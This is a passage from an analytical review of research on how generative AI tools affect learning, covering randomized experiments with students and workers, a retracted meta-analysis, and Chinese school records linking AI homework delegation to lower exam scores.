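If doing problems builds skill, the simplest explanation for all these results is that people who got answers from AI practiced less. This explanation fits the Turkish experiment well. Students with GPT Base mostly asked for solutions and showed a loss on matching exam problems, while students who had to work through the problems with GPT Tutor showed no loss.

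It is less clear what practice means in the fraction experiments. The participants were adults who had presumably learned fractions at school, so the control group may just have been refreshing an old skill. The final problems were also almost the same as the earlier ones. One of them, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to an earlier problem. The sum 2/3 + 1/4 appeared in two of the earlier problems and two of the three final ones, so people in the control group had already worked it out by hand a few minutes before. They may have been ahead because they were warmed up, which would be a very narrow benefit of practice. Researchers could test this by adding a group that spends the first ten minutes on something unrelated to fractions.

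Another possibility is that people know just as much after using AI but lack the motivation to work without it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 people on everyday work tasks such as drafting emails. According to Fortune (2025), people who went from working with ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11 percent drop in intrinsic motivation and a 20 percent rise in boredom. According to Dataconomy (2025), their solo work was no better than the work of people who had never used AI, and sometimes slightly worse. So motivation can fall noticeably while the quality of the work changes little, at least in tasks that people already know how to do.

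AI can also help people keep working. Five of the programming students interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) said it relieved their frustration when they were stuck. But students also described turning to AI when stuck or short of time, because working alone then seemed to take too much time or effort.

Liu and colleagues suggest a more specific reason why people might give up. Seeing an AI finish a problem in seconds changes people's sense of how long one should take, and by contrast, doing one by hand feels like more work than before. They also suggest that people who don't work through problems alone never find out what they are capable of, and so stop too early.

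A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Skinner’s AI*, describes the same results as extinction, the behaviorist term for what happens when an action stops bringing its usual reward. On this view, the experiments show how people react just after losing a helpful tool and provide little evidence about their skills. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

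*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) provides some evidence against the contrast effect. It compared five conditions, including one with ordinary AI help and one without AI. On the later unaided test, the group that had used ordinary AI help rated their mental effort only 0.2 points higher than the no-AI group on a nine-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.792). But the two groups had also reported almost the same effort during the learning phase. If the AI hadn't made that phase feel easier, there was no contrast for people to notice afterward.

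The Turkish students' results are harder to explain by the loss of a tool alone. Students with GPT Tutor lost the more helpful tool and were willing to give up more exam time to get it back, yet they did as well as the control group. An explanation based on instant answers could still be right, since GPT Tutor never gave them any.

Liu and colleagues emphasized to participants that their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right, so anyone who skipped a problem earned the same money in less time. Because this rule applied to both groups, it can't have caused the gap by itself, but it could have widened it, since people who had just seen an AI do the work had little reason to start doing it themselves. But the loss also appeared in the Turkish school, where the exam counted toward students' grades.

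In the second and third experiments, the two groups also received different instructions, which may have favored the control group. The researchers encouraged the control group to take their time and, in the fraction experiment, to use pen and paper. They told the AI group that it could ask for hints, answers or solutions. People who already have paper in front of them and have been told not to hurry are probably less likely to skip the next problem.

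Testing people a day later and paying them for correct answers would distinguish between most of these explanations. Boredom and contrast effects should have faded by then, but people who had missed useful practice should still be behind. Two of the researchers from the Turkish experiment have since studied chess clubs. According to Knowledge at Wharton, players who could request AI help whenever they wanted were still behind weeks after their training ended.

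## Experiments in which AI left learning unchanged or improved it

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates a fixed amount of time to study a new topic, with or without ChatGPT. Students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored higher when tested without AI, both on the same day and a week later.

### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

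The 211 students attended Middlebury College, where most students already used AI. Each was assigned one of three topics that few of them knew much about: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. They got about 30 percent of the questions right on a short multiple-choice test beforehand. They then had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic, starting from an introductory text, and write an essay of about 500 words on it.

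The researchers ran two computer labs at a time and randomly chose which one could use AI. Students in that lab had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open in their browser. Students in the other lab could search the web but not use AI. Everyone then answered five new questions without help. About a week later they returned for a ten-question test and a second essay on the same topic, again without help. They hadn't known there would be more tests, and only 5 percent had looked anything up in between.

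| Outcome | Control group | AI allowed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 56% | 64% | 0.28 SD (p = 0.021) |
| Test, one week later | 50% | 54% | 0.21 SD (p = 0.068) |
| Essay written with or without AI (0–10) | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.34 SD (p = 0.024) |
| Essay one week later, no AI (0–10) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.24 SD (p = 0.083) |

On the five-question test, the gain was about one extra right answer for every three students. But the comparison includes everyone who was allowed to use AI, and about a third of them never opened the ChatGPT account. If access made no difference to those students, the gain for the rest was about 0.41 SD on the same day and 0.30 SD a week later.

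Some of the same-day gain came from cheating. About 11 percent of the students who had been allowed to use AI later admitted using forbidden help on the first test, compared with 1 percent of the control group. The gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD when Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted cheating, and to 0.24 SD when they excluded only those the proctors had caught. By their rough estimate, cheating accounts for a fifth of the gain. Nobody seems to have cheated on the test a week later, so that test is better evidence, but its result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

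The tests were also short, and multiple-choice questions let students recognize an answer they couldn't have produced. The second essay was more demanding, and students' scores for using evidence and examples rose the most (0.35 SD). The essay results are less settled than the test scores. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that essay quality changed little while students had AI, but in the October version they reported a clear improvement. None of the tests measured whether students got better at writing essays in general, or at learning the next topic on their own.

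Both groups spent nearly all of the 35 minutes on the task. The share of that time spent writing was 5.3 percentage points lower for students with access to AI, and the share spent reading and searching was 4.4 points higher. This shift of less than two minutes seems too small to explain the whole gain. The students with AI probably also learned more from each minute of reading, since their most common use of ChatGPT was to have it explain concepts.

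### A model of when AI helps

Contractor and Reyes describe the trade-off in a simple economic model. A student chooses how much effort to put into research, r, which means reading and searching, and how much to put into writing, w. Both produce knowledge, K, and the quality of her essay, Q, depends on her writing and on what she knows:

K = θᵣ·r + θ_w·w

Q = w + φ·K

Here θᵣ and θ_w are how much she learns from each unit of research and writing, and φ is how much of her knowledge shows in the essay. She values each unit of knowledge at ω_K and each unit of essay quality at ω_Q. Her payoff is this total value minus the burden of effort, (r² + w²)/2μ. Each extra unit of effort adds more burden than the last, and a higher μ makes effort easier. She chooses r and w to maximize her payoff.

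Suppose θᵣ, θ_w, φ, ω_K, ω_Q and μ all equal 1. One unit of reading gives her one unit of knowledge, which is worth 1 in itself and 1 for improving the essay. She keeps reading until the effort of another unit outweighs this gain of 2, which happens at r = 2. A unit of writing is worth the same 2 plus 1 for its direct effect on the essay, so w = 3. Her knowledge is 2 + 3 = 5.

AI can change this in two ways. As a tutor, it raises what she learns from each unit of research from θᵣ to θᵣ + τ. The table uses τ = 0.5, meaning that she learns 50 percent more from each unit. AI can also write the essay for her. Her own knowledge and writing then no longer affect the essay's quality, so she has less reason to research or write.

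| What the student does | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Uses AI as a tutor and writes the essay | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Uses AI as a tutor and has it write the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

The student who writes her own essay gains 2.5 units of knowledge. She learns more from each unit of reading, so she also reads more. The student who delegates loses 3 units because the essay no longer gives her a reason to work, and another 1.25 because she reads too little to benefit fully from the tutor. Her net change is 2.5 − 3 − 1.25 = −1.75.

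In this model, AI always helps a student who uses it as a tutor and still writes the essay. A student who delegates the essay can also learn more than she would without AI, but only if the tutor is good enough. With these numbers, it would have to double what she learns from each unit of reading just to bring her back to 5. If students differ only in how much they value the time saved, the class learns more on average as long as fewer than about 59 percent delegate. The average can therefore rise even when some students learn much less.

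In the model with τ = 0.5, the student's own essay would have a quality of 10.5, but she'll accept an AI essay of about 7.4 or better because it saves her so much effort, even if she puts no value on her time. If she valued knowledge twice as much, she would accept only an AI essay of about 11.6 or better. Better AI should therefore lead more students to delegate, unless it also becomes a better tutor or students have more reason to care about learning. Students in the experiment had such a reason, because each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery.

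Contractor and Reyes built their model to explain their results, so its fit with those results isn't independent evidence for it. They assumed that AI tutoring helps and that a student learns nothing from reading an essay the AI wrote for her. Research on worked examples gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

### Students who asked for explanations and students who delegated

A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the students by how they had used it. Sixty-one percent of users had it explain concepts or comment on their work, 9 percent had it do the work, and 27 percent did both. The rest used it only for unrelated things. The table shows each group's difference from the control group in standard deviations.

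| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Test, same day | Essay with AI | Test, week later | Essay, week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-seeking | 46 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Mixed | 20 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Delegation | 7 | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who delegated handed in far better essays than the control group, but did no better when writing on their own a week later, as the model predicts. But only seven students delegated, and the margin of error on their later test score is nearly 0.8 SD, so they may have lost a great deal or even gained. The groups also depend on who classifies the logs. A language model counted 18 students as delegating instead of seven.

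The mixed users' results complicate the case against delegation. Detection software classified more than half of the text in their essays as AI-generated, yet they scored highest on the first test and were still slightly ahead of the explanation-seeking group a week later. They may have used the time they saved on writing to understand the material, or they may have been quicker learners to begin with.

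Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated that it had raised their later test score by 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9, whereas the Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less. The control group thought AI would have raised their score by 25.5 points.

### No difference in Esperanto

Franco and colleagues (2026) also gave students a fixed session but found no gain. According to Contractor and Reyes's summary, 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto, an invented language, and then about 20 minutes of practice questions. One group could only browse the web, another could also use ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT and brief written guidance on using it to learn.

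On a 15-question exam without AI, the group with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 0.04 SD above the control group, and the group with guidance scored 0.12 SD below it. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error is around 0.2 SD, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions than the control group but did about as well on the exam. They may have learned more from each question because ChatGPT explained the answers, or the control group may have learned very little from the extra questions.

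Students who received the guidance pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their exam scores didn't improve. Students who pasted a lot scored below the control average. If pasting were the main cause of their low scores, discouraging it should have raised scores at least a little, so some of these students would probably have done badly anyway.

### Learning to write from an example

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used cover letters for job applications to test the learning-by-doing claim that reading a finished answer can't replace doing the task. In the first experiment, 2,238 adults had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as keeping text short and easy to read. A random third then practiced by rewriting a poor cover letter on their own. Another third practiced with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the principles,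 and the rest had no practice. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

People who practiced with AI spent less time on the practice letter than people who practiced alone (3.7 minutes versus 4.2) and typed about a quarter as much. But they wrote better letters on the unaided test, by 0.38 SD, and the advantage was just as large the next day (0.41 SD).

A further experiment with 2,003 people helps explain why. One group only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten and could not edit it. They spent even less time than the people who practiced with the tool and improved just as much. Seeing the example seems to have been enough, much as it was for Sweller and Cooper's algebra students.

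Examples looked good in this comparison partly because practicing alone helped so little. A day later, people who had practiced alone wrote no better than people who hadn't practiced. They had practiced for only four minutes, with no feedback except one suggestion at the end. More practice, or practice with good feedback, would have been a harder comparison. In another experiment, Lira and colleagues had professional editors comment on people's letters and rewrite them. The AI group still did better on the unaided test, but by only 0.20 SD.

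The scoring also favored the AI tool. GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles the tool was set up to apply, so participants who used it had seen an example of almost exactly what would score well. When people chose which applicant they would rather interview from pairs of letters from the first experiment, they picked letters from the AI group 54 percent of the time and letters from the group that practiced alone 50 percent of the time, a real but modest difference. They didn't prefer the AI group's letters to those of people who had worked with an editor.

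Lira and colleagues doubt that the result carries over to mathematics or programming. A reader can see what makes a good cover letter good, such as short sentences and key points in a list, but often can't tell from the answer to a programming problem how anyone arrived at it. For example, a programmer who reads a finished download script can see that it catches errors inside each download, but may not see why.

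### Tasks from work

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a realistic office problem. An email from an imaginary boss described trouble at a business, such as a cafeteria, and participants had to study a report, work out the cause and write a reply proposing a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The researchers compared people who had completed at least half of a college-level degree to people with less education.

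The assistant improved the less educated group's replies by 1.24 SD and the more educated group's by 0.83 SD. Immediately afterward, without AI, all participants had to explain the cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report. Among the less educated, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 SD higher than those who hadn't. Among the more educated, the gain was smaller and not significant.

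The less educated group kept about a seventh of its gain once the assistant was gone. That is still evidence that people learn something from work an AI has helped them with. But the questions were about the same case the AI had just helped them analyze, and Cruces and colleagues didn't give anyone a second case to solve. Someone who had read the assistant's diagnosis could repeat it without being any better at diagnosing another business.

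According to The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026), Autor and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms access to an AI tool for three months. The quality of those lawyers' work rose by 0.34 SD after 10 days and 0.38 SD after 90, and junior lawyers gained the most. On a final test without AI, the lawyers who had used the tool still scored 0.32 SD higher than the others.

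That lasting gain was mostly among senior lawyers, who scored 0.45 SD higher than senior lawyers without the tool. Juniors' results were more spread out than those of juniors without AI, with more doing well and more doing badly. According to The Signal, the researchers think people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI help into lasting skill. A senior lawyer who reads an AI draft can tell which parts improve on her own work, while a junior may accept the whole draft without seeing why it is good.

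The worked-example research would lead us to expect the opposite, with beginners gaining most. But a junior patent lawyer isn't a complete beginner, and nobody made these lawyers study the drafts. The separate estimates for seniors and juniors must also be rough, since the trial had only 133 lawyers in total. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a plan to combine the tool with training on how best to use AI in drafting, so some of the gain may have come from the training.

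Early AI use may also have helped law students. Midwest Frontier AI, a blog, describes a randomized trial at the University of Minnesota Law School with about 100 second- and third-year students, in which one group used AI from the outset and the other only for final editing. In the podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, discusses the surprising result that students who used AI early did better later, even without it. These students also had prior training, with at least a year of law school behind them.

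### What the average effect hides

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other randomized experiments in which students studied with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI raised test scores by 0.19 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), about the same as their own result after a week.

The average covers very different kinds of study. Some lasted for a single session and others for weeks. Some used ordinary chatbots and others used purpose-built tutors. Even among the ordinary chatbots, results varied widely:

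| What students were learning | Effect on a test without AI |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, Turkey | −0.19 SD |
| Pediatric cardiology, China | −0.07 SD |
| Java programming, Germany | −0.01 SD |
| Esperanto, Britain | 0.04 SD |
| Python programming, Germany (two experiments) | 0.25 and 0.42 SD |
| Orthopedics, China | 0.40 SD |
| Radiation biology, Cyprus | 0.52 SD |
| Operative dentistry, China | 0.67 SD |

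The confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29 SD is for the average effect across such studies. The effect at the next school to try a chatbot could fall outside that range, and might well be negative. The two largest effects in the table come from experiments with fewer than 200 students, where chance affects results more. If researchers and journals are more likely to publish encouraging results, the average will be too high.

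Contractor and Reyes also included only studies of students, which excluded Shen and Tamkin's experiment with working programmers and the large cover-letter experiments. The programming and cover-letter results would have moved the average in opposite directions.

The best-known average of this kind was much higher, but the journal that published it has retracted the paper. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month. Other researchers later cited it more than 500 times.

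Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway then checked the calculations and found that the paper's own chart of the individual results implied an effect closer to 0.5, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*. Wang and Fan had also given the studies the wrong weights, mislabeled several of them and included one that had itself been retracted. Many of the studies didn't properly account for other differences between the groups. The journal retracted the paper in May 2026, citing discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's messages.

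The retracted paper was no evidence that ChatGPT helps students, but its retraction doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help them. In Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson describes a review by František Bartoš and colleagues of almost 70 meta-analyses on AI and learning. They found publication bias and extreme differences between studies. They thought it plausible that AI could help, but concluded that the evidence was too weak to support recommendations for schools. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the studies behind two of the meta-analyses, including Wang and Fan's, and found that in most of them the ChatGPT and control groups differed in how they were taught as well as in whether they used ChatGPT.

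Contractor and Reyes avoided some of these problems by including only studies with random assignment, a control group without AI and a test without AI. The average effect in those studies is less than a quarter of what Wang and Fan reported, and publication bias could still be inflating this smaller figure.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from whether students could stop early. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students couldn't leave until at least 50 minutes after the session began, so they gained little by rushing. In Bergh and Vassar's programming experiment, students with ChatGPT worked for about a third less time than the others and remembered less.

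The two results may be more compatible than they look. Contractor and Reyes's control group improved by about 26 percentage points during the session, and students with access to AI improved by about 33, which is 28 percent more in the same time. Suppose learning is proportional to time, and the students with AI had been free to stop early and had worked 32 percent less, as Bergh and Vassar's students did. They would have learned more per minute than the control group but 13 percent less overall (1.28 × 0.68 = 0.87).

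Time spent working can't explain all the differences in learning, though. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment worked about as long with AI as without it but learned less, while people who practiced writing cover letters with AI worked for less time and learned more.

It also matters whether the AI can do the part of the work that teaches what the test measures. Contractor and Reyes's students could have ChatGPT write the essay, but the test was about facts they could pick up by reading, so a student who delegated the writing still had some reason to read. In the Turkish classes, students were practicing how to solve a kind of problem, and the chatbot could solve it for them. The dental students spent a week learning operative skills from videos, with or without ChatGPT, and then took a test in virtual reality. ChatGPT could explain a procedure to them, but they had to make the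 movements themselves.

The two Python experiments in Germany provide only weak evidence against this explanation, which suggests that AI should do more harm when copying is easier. In one of them, the software accidentally prevented students from copying and pasting. The explanation predicts a larger gain in that experiment, but the gain was smaller (0.25 SD, compared with 0.42 SD in the other). The evidence is weak because neither gain was statistically significant and the experiments differed in other ways.

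The distinction between facts and procedures explains only part of the pattern, since rewriting a letter is a procedure and people learned it from an AI example. Whether the finished product shows the method seems to matter more. A letter shows its method better than the answer to a fraction problem does. A program falls in between, because all of its steps are visible but the reasons for them often aren't.

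The test can also favor one group of participants. Cruces and colleagues asked about a case that the AI had just explained, which favors people who read its answer carefully, while Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions favor people who have just fixed their own errors.

Finally, the control groups differ because practicing alone teaches more in some subjects than in others. A programmer who makes a mistake soon sees an error message or the wrong output, and can try again until the program works. Someone rewriting a cover letter alone can finish without finding out that it is too long. An AI example gives the letter writer guidance that solo practice lacks, whereas a programmer who takes a finished solution misses feedback she would have gotten by working alone.

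## School and workplace records

Most experiments on AI and learning last an hour or two and use a tool and task chosen by the researchers. At home, students choose which AI to use, how often and for what, and may use it for years. School records cover those years, but cause and effect are harder to establish from them because students were not randomly assigned to use AI. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, cites a Stanford review that found credible causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in education.

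Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese students in nine subjects. They found that students who started using AI finished their homework faster and got higher marks for it, but did much worse in exams.

### Thirty months in one Chinese county

The students were in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in a central Chinese county of more than a million people. Every month they took closed-book exams in seven or nine subjects, depending on their grade. They did their weekly homework through a digital platform, which recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment. In late June 2025, the local education bureau asked them in which month they first used generative AI. About 80 percent had started by then, up from almost none in September 2022. The most popular tools were Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and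 students used them most often for mathematics.

Comparing the exam scores of users and non-users could mislead, because the two groups may have differed all along. Comparing users' scores before and after they started could also mislead, because the exams may have got harder in the meantime. Difference-in-differences is a method that combines the two comparisons. Here is an invented example with four numbers:

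| Average exam score | Before | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who started using AI | 100 | 81 | −19 |
| Students who never used AI | 98 | 99 | +1 |

The non-users' scores rose by one point, so the users' scores would presumably have risen by one point too without AI. They fell by 19 points instead, so the estimated effect is −19 − 1 = −20 points. The users' two-point head start doesn't affect the result, because the method compares each group with its own earlier score.

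The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which researchers call parallel trends. If the users' scores would have dropped by five points anyway, perhaps because they had lost interest in school, the true effect of AI in this example would be −14. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, but researchers can check whether the two groups' scores moved together beforehand. In this county they did, with the users' average exam score staying within about 0.2 percent of the non-users' average during the ten months before the users started using AI.

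Students started using AI in different months, so Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison separately for each starting month and averaged the results. They put all scores on a scale where 100 is the average for students who hadn't started. Six to ten months after starting, students' homework scores were 18 percent higher, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Their monthly exam scores were 20 percent lower.

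The exam loss was small in the first month and grew for about six months, while homework times kept falling. The researchers think students needed time to work out how to get their homework done with a general-purpose chatbot. In the Turkish experiment, the exam loss appeared within one lesson, but those students had a tool that already contained the problems.

Students lost most in politics and geography, and few experiments have tested subjects like these. The average loss was 27 percent in the social sciences, about 22 percent in mathematics and the sciences, 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese. The top third of students lost 24 percent and the bottom third 16 percent, which fits the prediction that people who could have solved the problems themselves lose the most from ready-made answers.

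China also has two high-stakes entrance exams, one for senior high school and one for college. Panels of experts outside the schools write and grade them, and they cover several years of material. Losses on these exams built up much more slowly:

| Students | Monthly exam, June 2025 | Entrance exam, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 9, all AI users | −14% | −7% |
| Grade 12, all AI users | −11% | −7% |
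| Grade 9, started at least two years earlier | −21% | −24% |
| Grade 12, started at least two years earlier | −14% | −18% |

The 18 and 24 percent losses apply only to students who had used AI for two years or more. The average user lost about 7 percent. People often quote the larger figures without saying whom they apply to. Riley, for example, presents them as falls in overall student performance. By June 2025, AI had lowered the average exam score of all students in the county, including those who didn't use it, by an estimated 9.9 percent.

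The slow decline also suggests that students mainly failed to learn new material, rather than losing what they already knew. Recent AI users did much worse on monthly exams, which test recent lessons, than on entrance exams. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the entrance-exam material before then, without AI. If AI use had damaged existing knowledge, recent users should have done badly on that older material too.

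### Students who finished very fast

Students without AI rarely finished a homework assignment in less than 50 minutes. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent did, and half of the whole group finished in less than 45. These fast students got high homework scores, about what chatbots would be expected to get, and very low exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues call this homework outsourcing, which is the same as delegation. The platform recorded only times and scores, so delegation is an inference, but it's hard to think of another good explanation for students who do their homework faster and better than students without AI and then fail to do similar work in class.

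Homework scores also stopped being a useful sign of how much students were learning. Among students without AI, those with higher homework scores did better in exams, but among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher scores did worse.

AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes per assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, but got higher homework scores, so they probably used AI for at least some of the work. The researchers conclude that AI reduced the time most students spent learning, but not how much they learned per minute if they kept working.

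The second part of that conclusion is less secure, because the researchers grouped students by what they did after they started using AI. If AI makes every student learn less per minute, but only the most conscientious still spend an hour on their homework, their diligence could make up for the harm, and they would look no worse than an average student without AI. These students had roughly average exam scores before they started using AI, which counts against this explanation. But students with the same scores can differ in other ways, such as how closely their parents supervise them, and the researchers list this as a possibility.

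If students learn less because AI lets them finish early, comparing only students who spent equal time studying removes the harm we want to measure. The result therefore does not mean that AI is harmless once we account for study time.

The drop in exam scores was also surprisingly large for such a small cut in study time. Students in the county spend about 42 to 44 hours a week on schoolwork, including 7 to 9 hours on the main homework assignments. AI users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6 percent of their study time, but their exam scores fell by 20 percent. The researchers suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other schoolwork, that students who skip it get less out of later lessons, and that AI users probably delegate smaller tasks to AI as well.

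A simpler possibility is that a student who copies answers learns almost nothing in the 45 minutes she still spends on an assignment, so she loses all of the homework time, not just the part she saved. Seven to nine hours of homework is 17 to 20 percent of the school week. If every hour of schoolwork taught the same amount and exam scores were proportional to learning, that would explain most of the loss for students who delegate everything. Neither assumption can be quite right, but the calculation shows why the minutes saved are a poor guide to how much practice a student has missed.

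### How much of the loss is due to AI

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the study careful and rigorous and describes its effect as "extraordinarily large". The 20 percent loss in monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations. For comparison, Demombynes cites a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria, in which students gained 0.31 standard deviations.

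The number is so large partly because the researchers averaged each student's scores across subjects before calculating the standard deviation. A student who is strong in physics may be weak in history, so averages vary less from student to student than scores in any one subject. In this county, the standard deviation was about 26 points in mathematics but only 14.7 for the average across subjects. If AI lowers scores in every subject, averaging doesn't shrink the loss in the same way. The 20-point loss is therefore 20 / 14.7 = 1.4 SD, whereas the loss in mathematics alone was 22 points, or 0.84 SD. The mathematics figure compares more fairly with most other studies.

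It is still more than four times the 0.19 SD loss in the Turkish experiment. Strömberg and colleagues describe the two results as similar because they compare percentages, 22 percent in mathematics in China and 17 percent in Turkey. But the Turkish students' scores were already low, so a 17 percent loss was only about five points. A larger loss in China is plausible, since students there had been using AI for months, while the Turkish students had practiced with it for less than an hour before each exam.

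The whole analysis also depends on when students started using AI, which they reported themselves in a single survey in June 2025, sometimes more than two years later. Teachers told them to look up their registration date for each app, but nobody checked whether they did. If many had started before the month they gave, their exam scores should have begun to fall before that month, but the scores didn't. If they had registered long before they used the app much, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it did. More seriously, students whose marks had collapsed might wrongly remember starting with AI just before the collapse, which could make a gradual fall look sudden. However, homework times, which students had less reason to remember, changed at about the same point.

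The earliest reported start dates are the hardest to believe. The researchers estimate that students who had used AI for five months had lost about 25 percent in February 2023, but only about 16 percent by June 2025. The students in the February 2023 estimate said they had started in September 2022, and the researchers also follow a group that reportedly started that October. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, and Doubao followed in August 2023. The researchers argue that Chinese tools could answer school exam questions well early in the period, but the 90 percent accuracy they cite comes from tests of models released in late 2023.

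It's unclear what these first students were using. They may have meant older homework apps that look up the answer to a photographed question. In that case their losses would still fit the argument about missed practice, but generative AI wouldn't have caused them. If they had got the date wrong and started later, their scores shouldn't have fallen by a quarter so soon. Or perhaps they differed from other students in some way that also lowered their scores.

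This problem affects the most quoted results. A student who had used AI for two years before the June 2025 entrance exams must have started by June 2023, before most of the popular tools existed. The 18 and 24 percent losses come entirely from this small group. The 16 percent loss in June 2025 is much more reliable because it comes from students who started in January 2025, when capable chatbots were free and many classmates were starting to use them.

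By June 2025, only about one in five students had never used AI. They might have had strict parents or no phone of their own. Their exam scores in September 2022 were nearly the same as the other students', and slightly fewer of their parents worked in knowledge-intensive jobs. But the records don't show who had a phone, and similar past scores don't guarantee that the groups' scores would have remained similar without AI.

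One way to check this is to expand the comparison group to include students who hadn't started yet but would later. The researchers report that this made no difference. In their table, the estimates and standard errors for the two comparison groups are identical to two decimal places for exam scores, homework scores and homework times. Two different groups should give at least slightly different numbers, so the table may show the same analysis twice.

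Other things in students' lives may also have changed when they started using AI. Demombynes points out that many Chinese children live apart from parents who have moved away for work, and that these children do worse in school. If a student turned to AI because a parent had left, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of the parent's absence. Getting a first smartphone could distort the estimate in a similar way, since it would give a teenager AI, games and videos at the same time.

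Strömberg and colleagues have a good reply. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so most students who lost a parent's company or got a phone would have been non-users, and their scores should have fallen sharply too. But only five non-users' scores fell by more than 20 percent over six months. Demombynes accepts that other changes can't fully explain the declines and thinks they probably play a very small role, though they could mean the true effect of AI is somewhat smaller.

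The reply is almost too convincing, because one would expect illness, depression and family crises to cause more than five such falls among thousands of teenagers in two and a half years. Other details are also odd. Roughly three quarters of the families reportedly had a monthly income below 1,000 yuan, or about 140 dollars, although the county's economic output is nearly 6,000 dollars a year per person. The paper also gives the same standard deviation, 9.59, for homework scores and homework minutes. These may be coding or typing mistakes with little effect on the results, since the main estimates don't depend on income, but they are still reasons to want a second study before relying on the exact figures.

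The researchers also checked whether AI users might have affected everyone else. For example, teachers could have set easier exams when their classes began to struggle. This doesn't seem to have distorted the result, because the loss was about 23 percent on exams that were the same across the county. Non-users' scores also had no clear relationship with how many of their classmates used AI.

Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent on exams, and those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30 percent. Students chose how much to use it, so this isn't proof, but together with the timing and the homework records, it makes it likely that delegation lowered exam scores. The size of the effect is far less certain, though even half the published loss would be large for education research.

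A loss of 20 percent was easy to overlook because each teacher saw only one subject, where falls of that size are fairly common. Among students who did not use AI, about 4 percent of monthly records showed a drop that large in a given subject. School administrators saw little change in the county average until many more students had taken up AI. Students and parents saw the whole decline, but it happened gradually, while homework marks were going up.

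### Other student records

Difference-in-differences can also compare kinds of problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) examines records from mathematics software before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students could easily paste word problems into a chatbot, but graphing problems were harder to enter. According to FutureEd, the share of word problems that students got right in supervised exams fell to about 60 percent. The odds of a correct answer fell by roughly 25 percent, which implies that the earlier share was about 67 percent. Results on graphing problems did not decline. In unsupervised work, students got more word problems right than before.

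If the pandemic or distraction by phones had weakened students' mathematics in general, they should have done worse on graphs too. However, the researchers couldn't observe who used AI, and they had to assume that nothing else, such as a decline in reading skills, had affected word problems in particular. Still, this study's results point in the same direction as the Chinese study's, and its weaknesses are different, since it doesn't rely on anyone's memory or on a group of students who avoided AI.

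The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades and the effect points to outsourced work* describes a study of 319 college courses over eight fall semesters, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers used each course's syllabus from before ChatGPT to see how much of the work was writing and coding. In courses with a lot of it, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, mainly because homework grades went up. These grades reflect assisted performance, so they don't show whether the students learned less.

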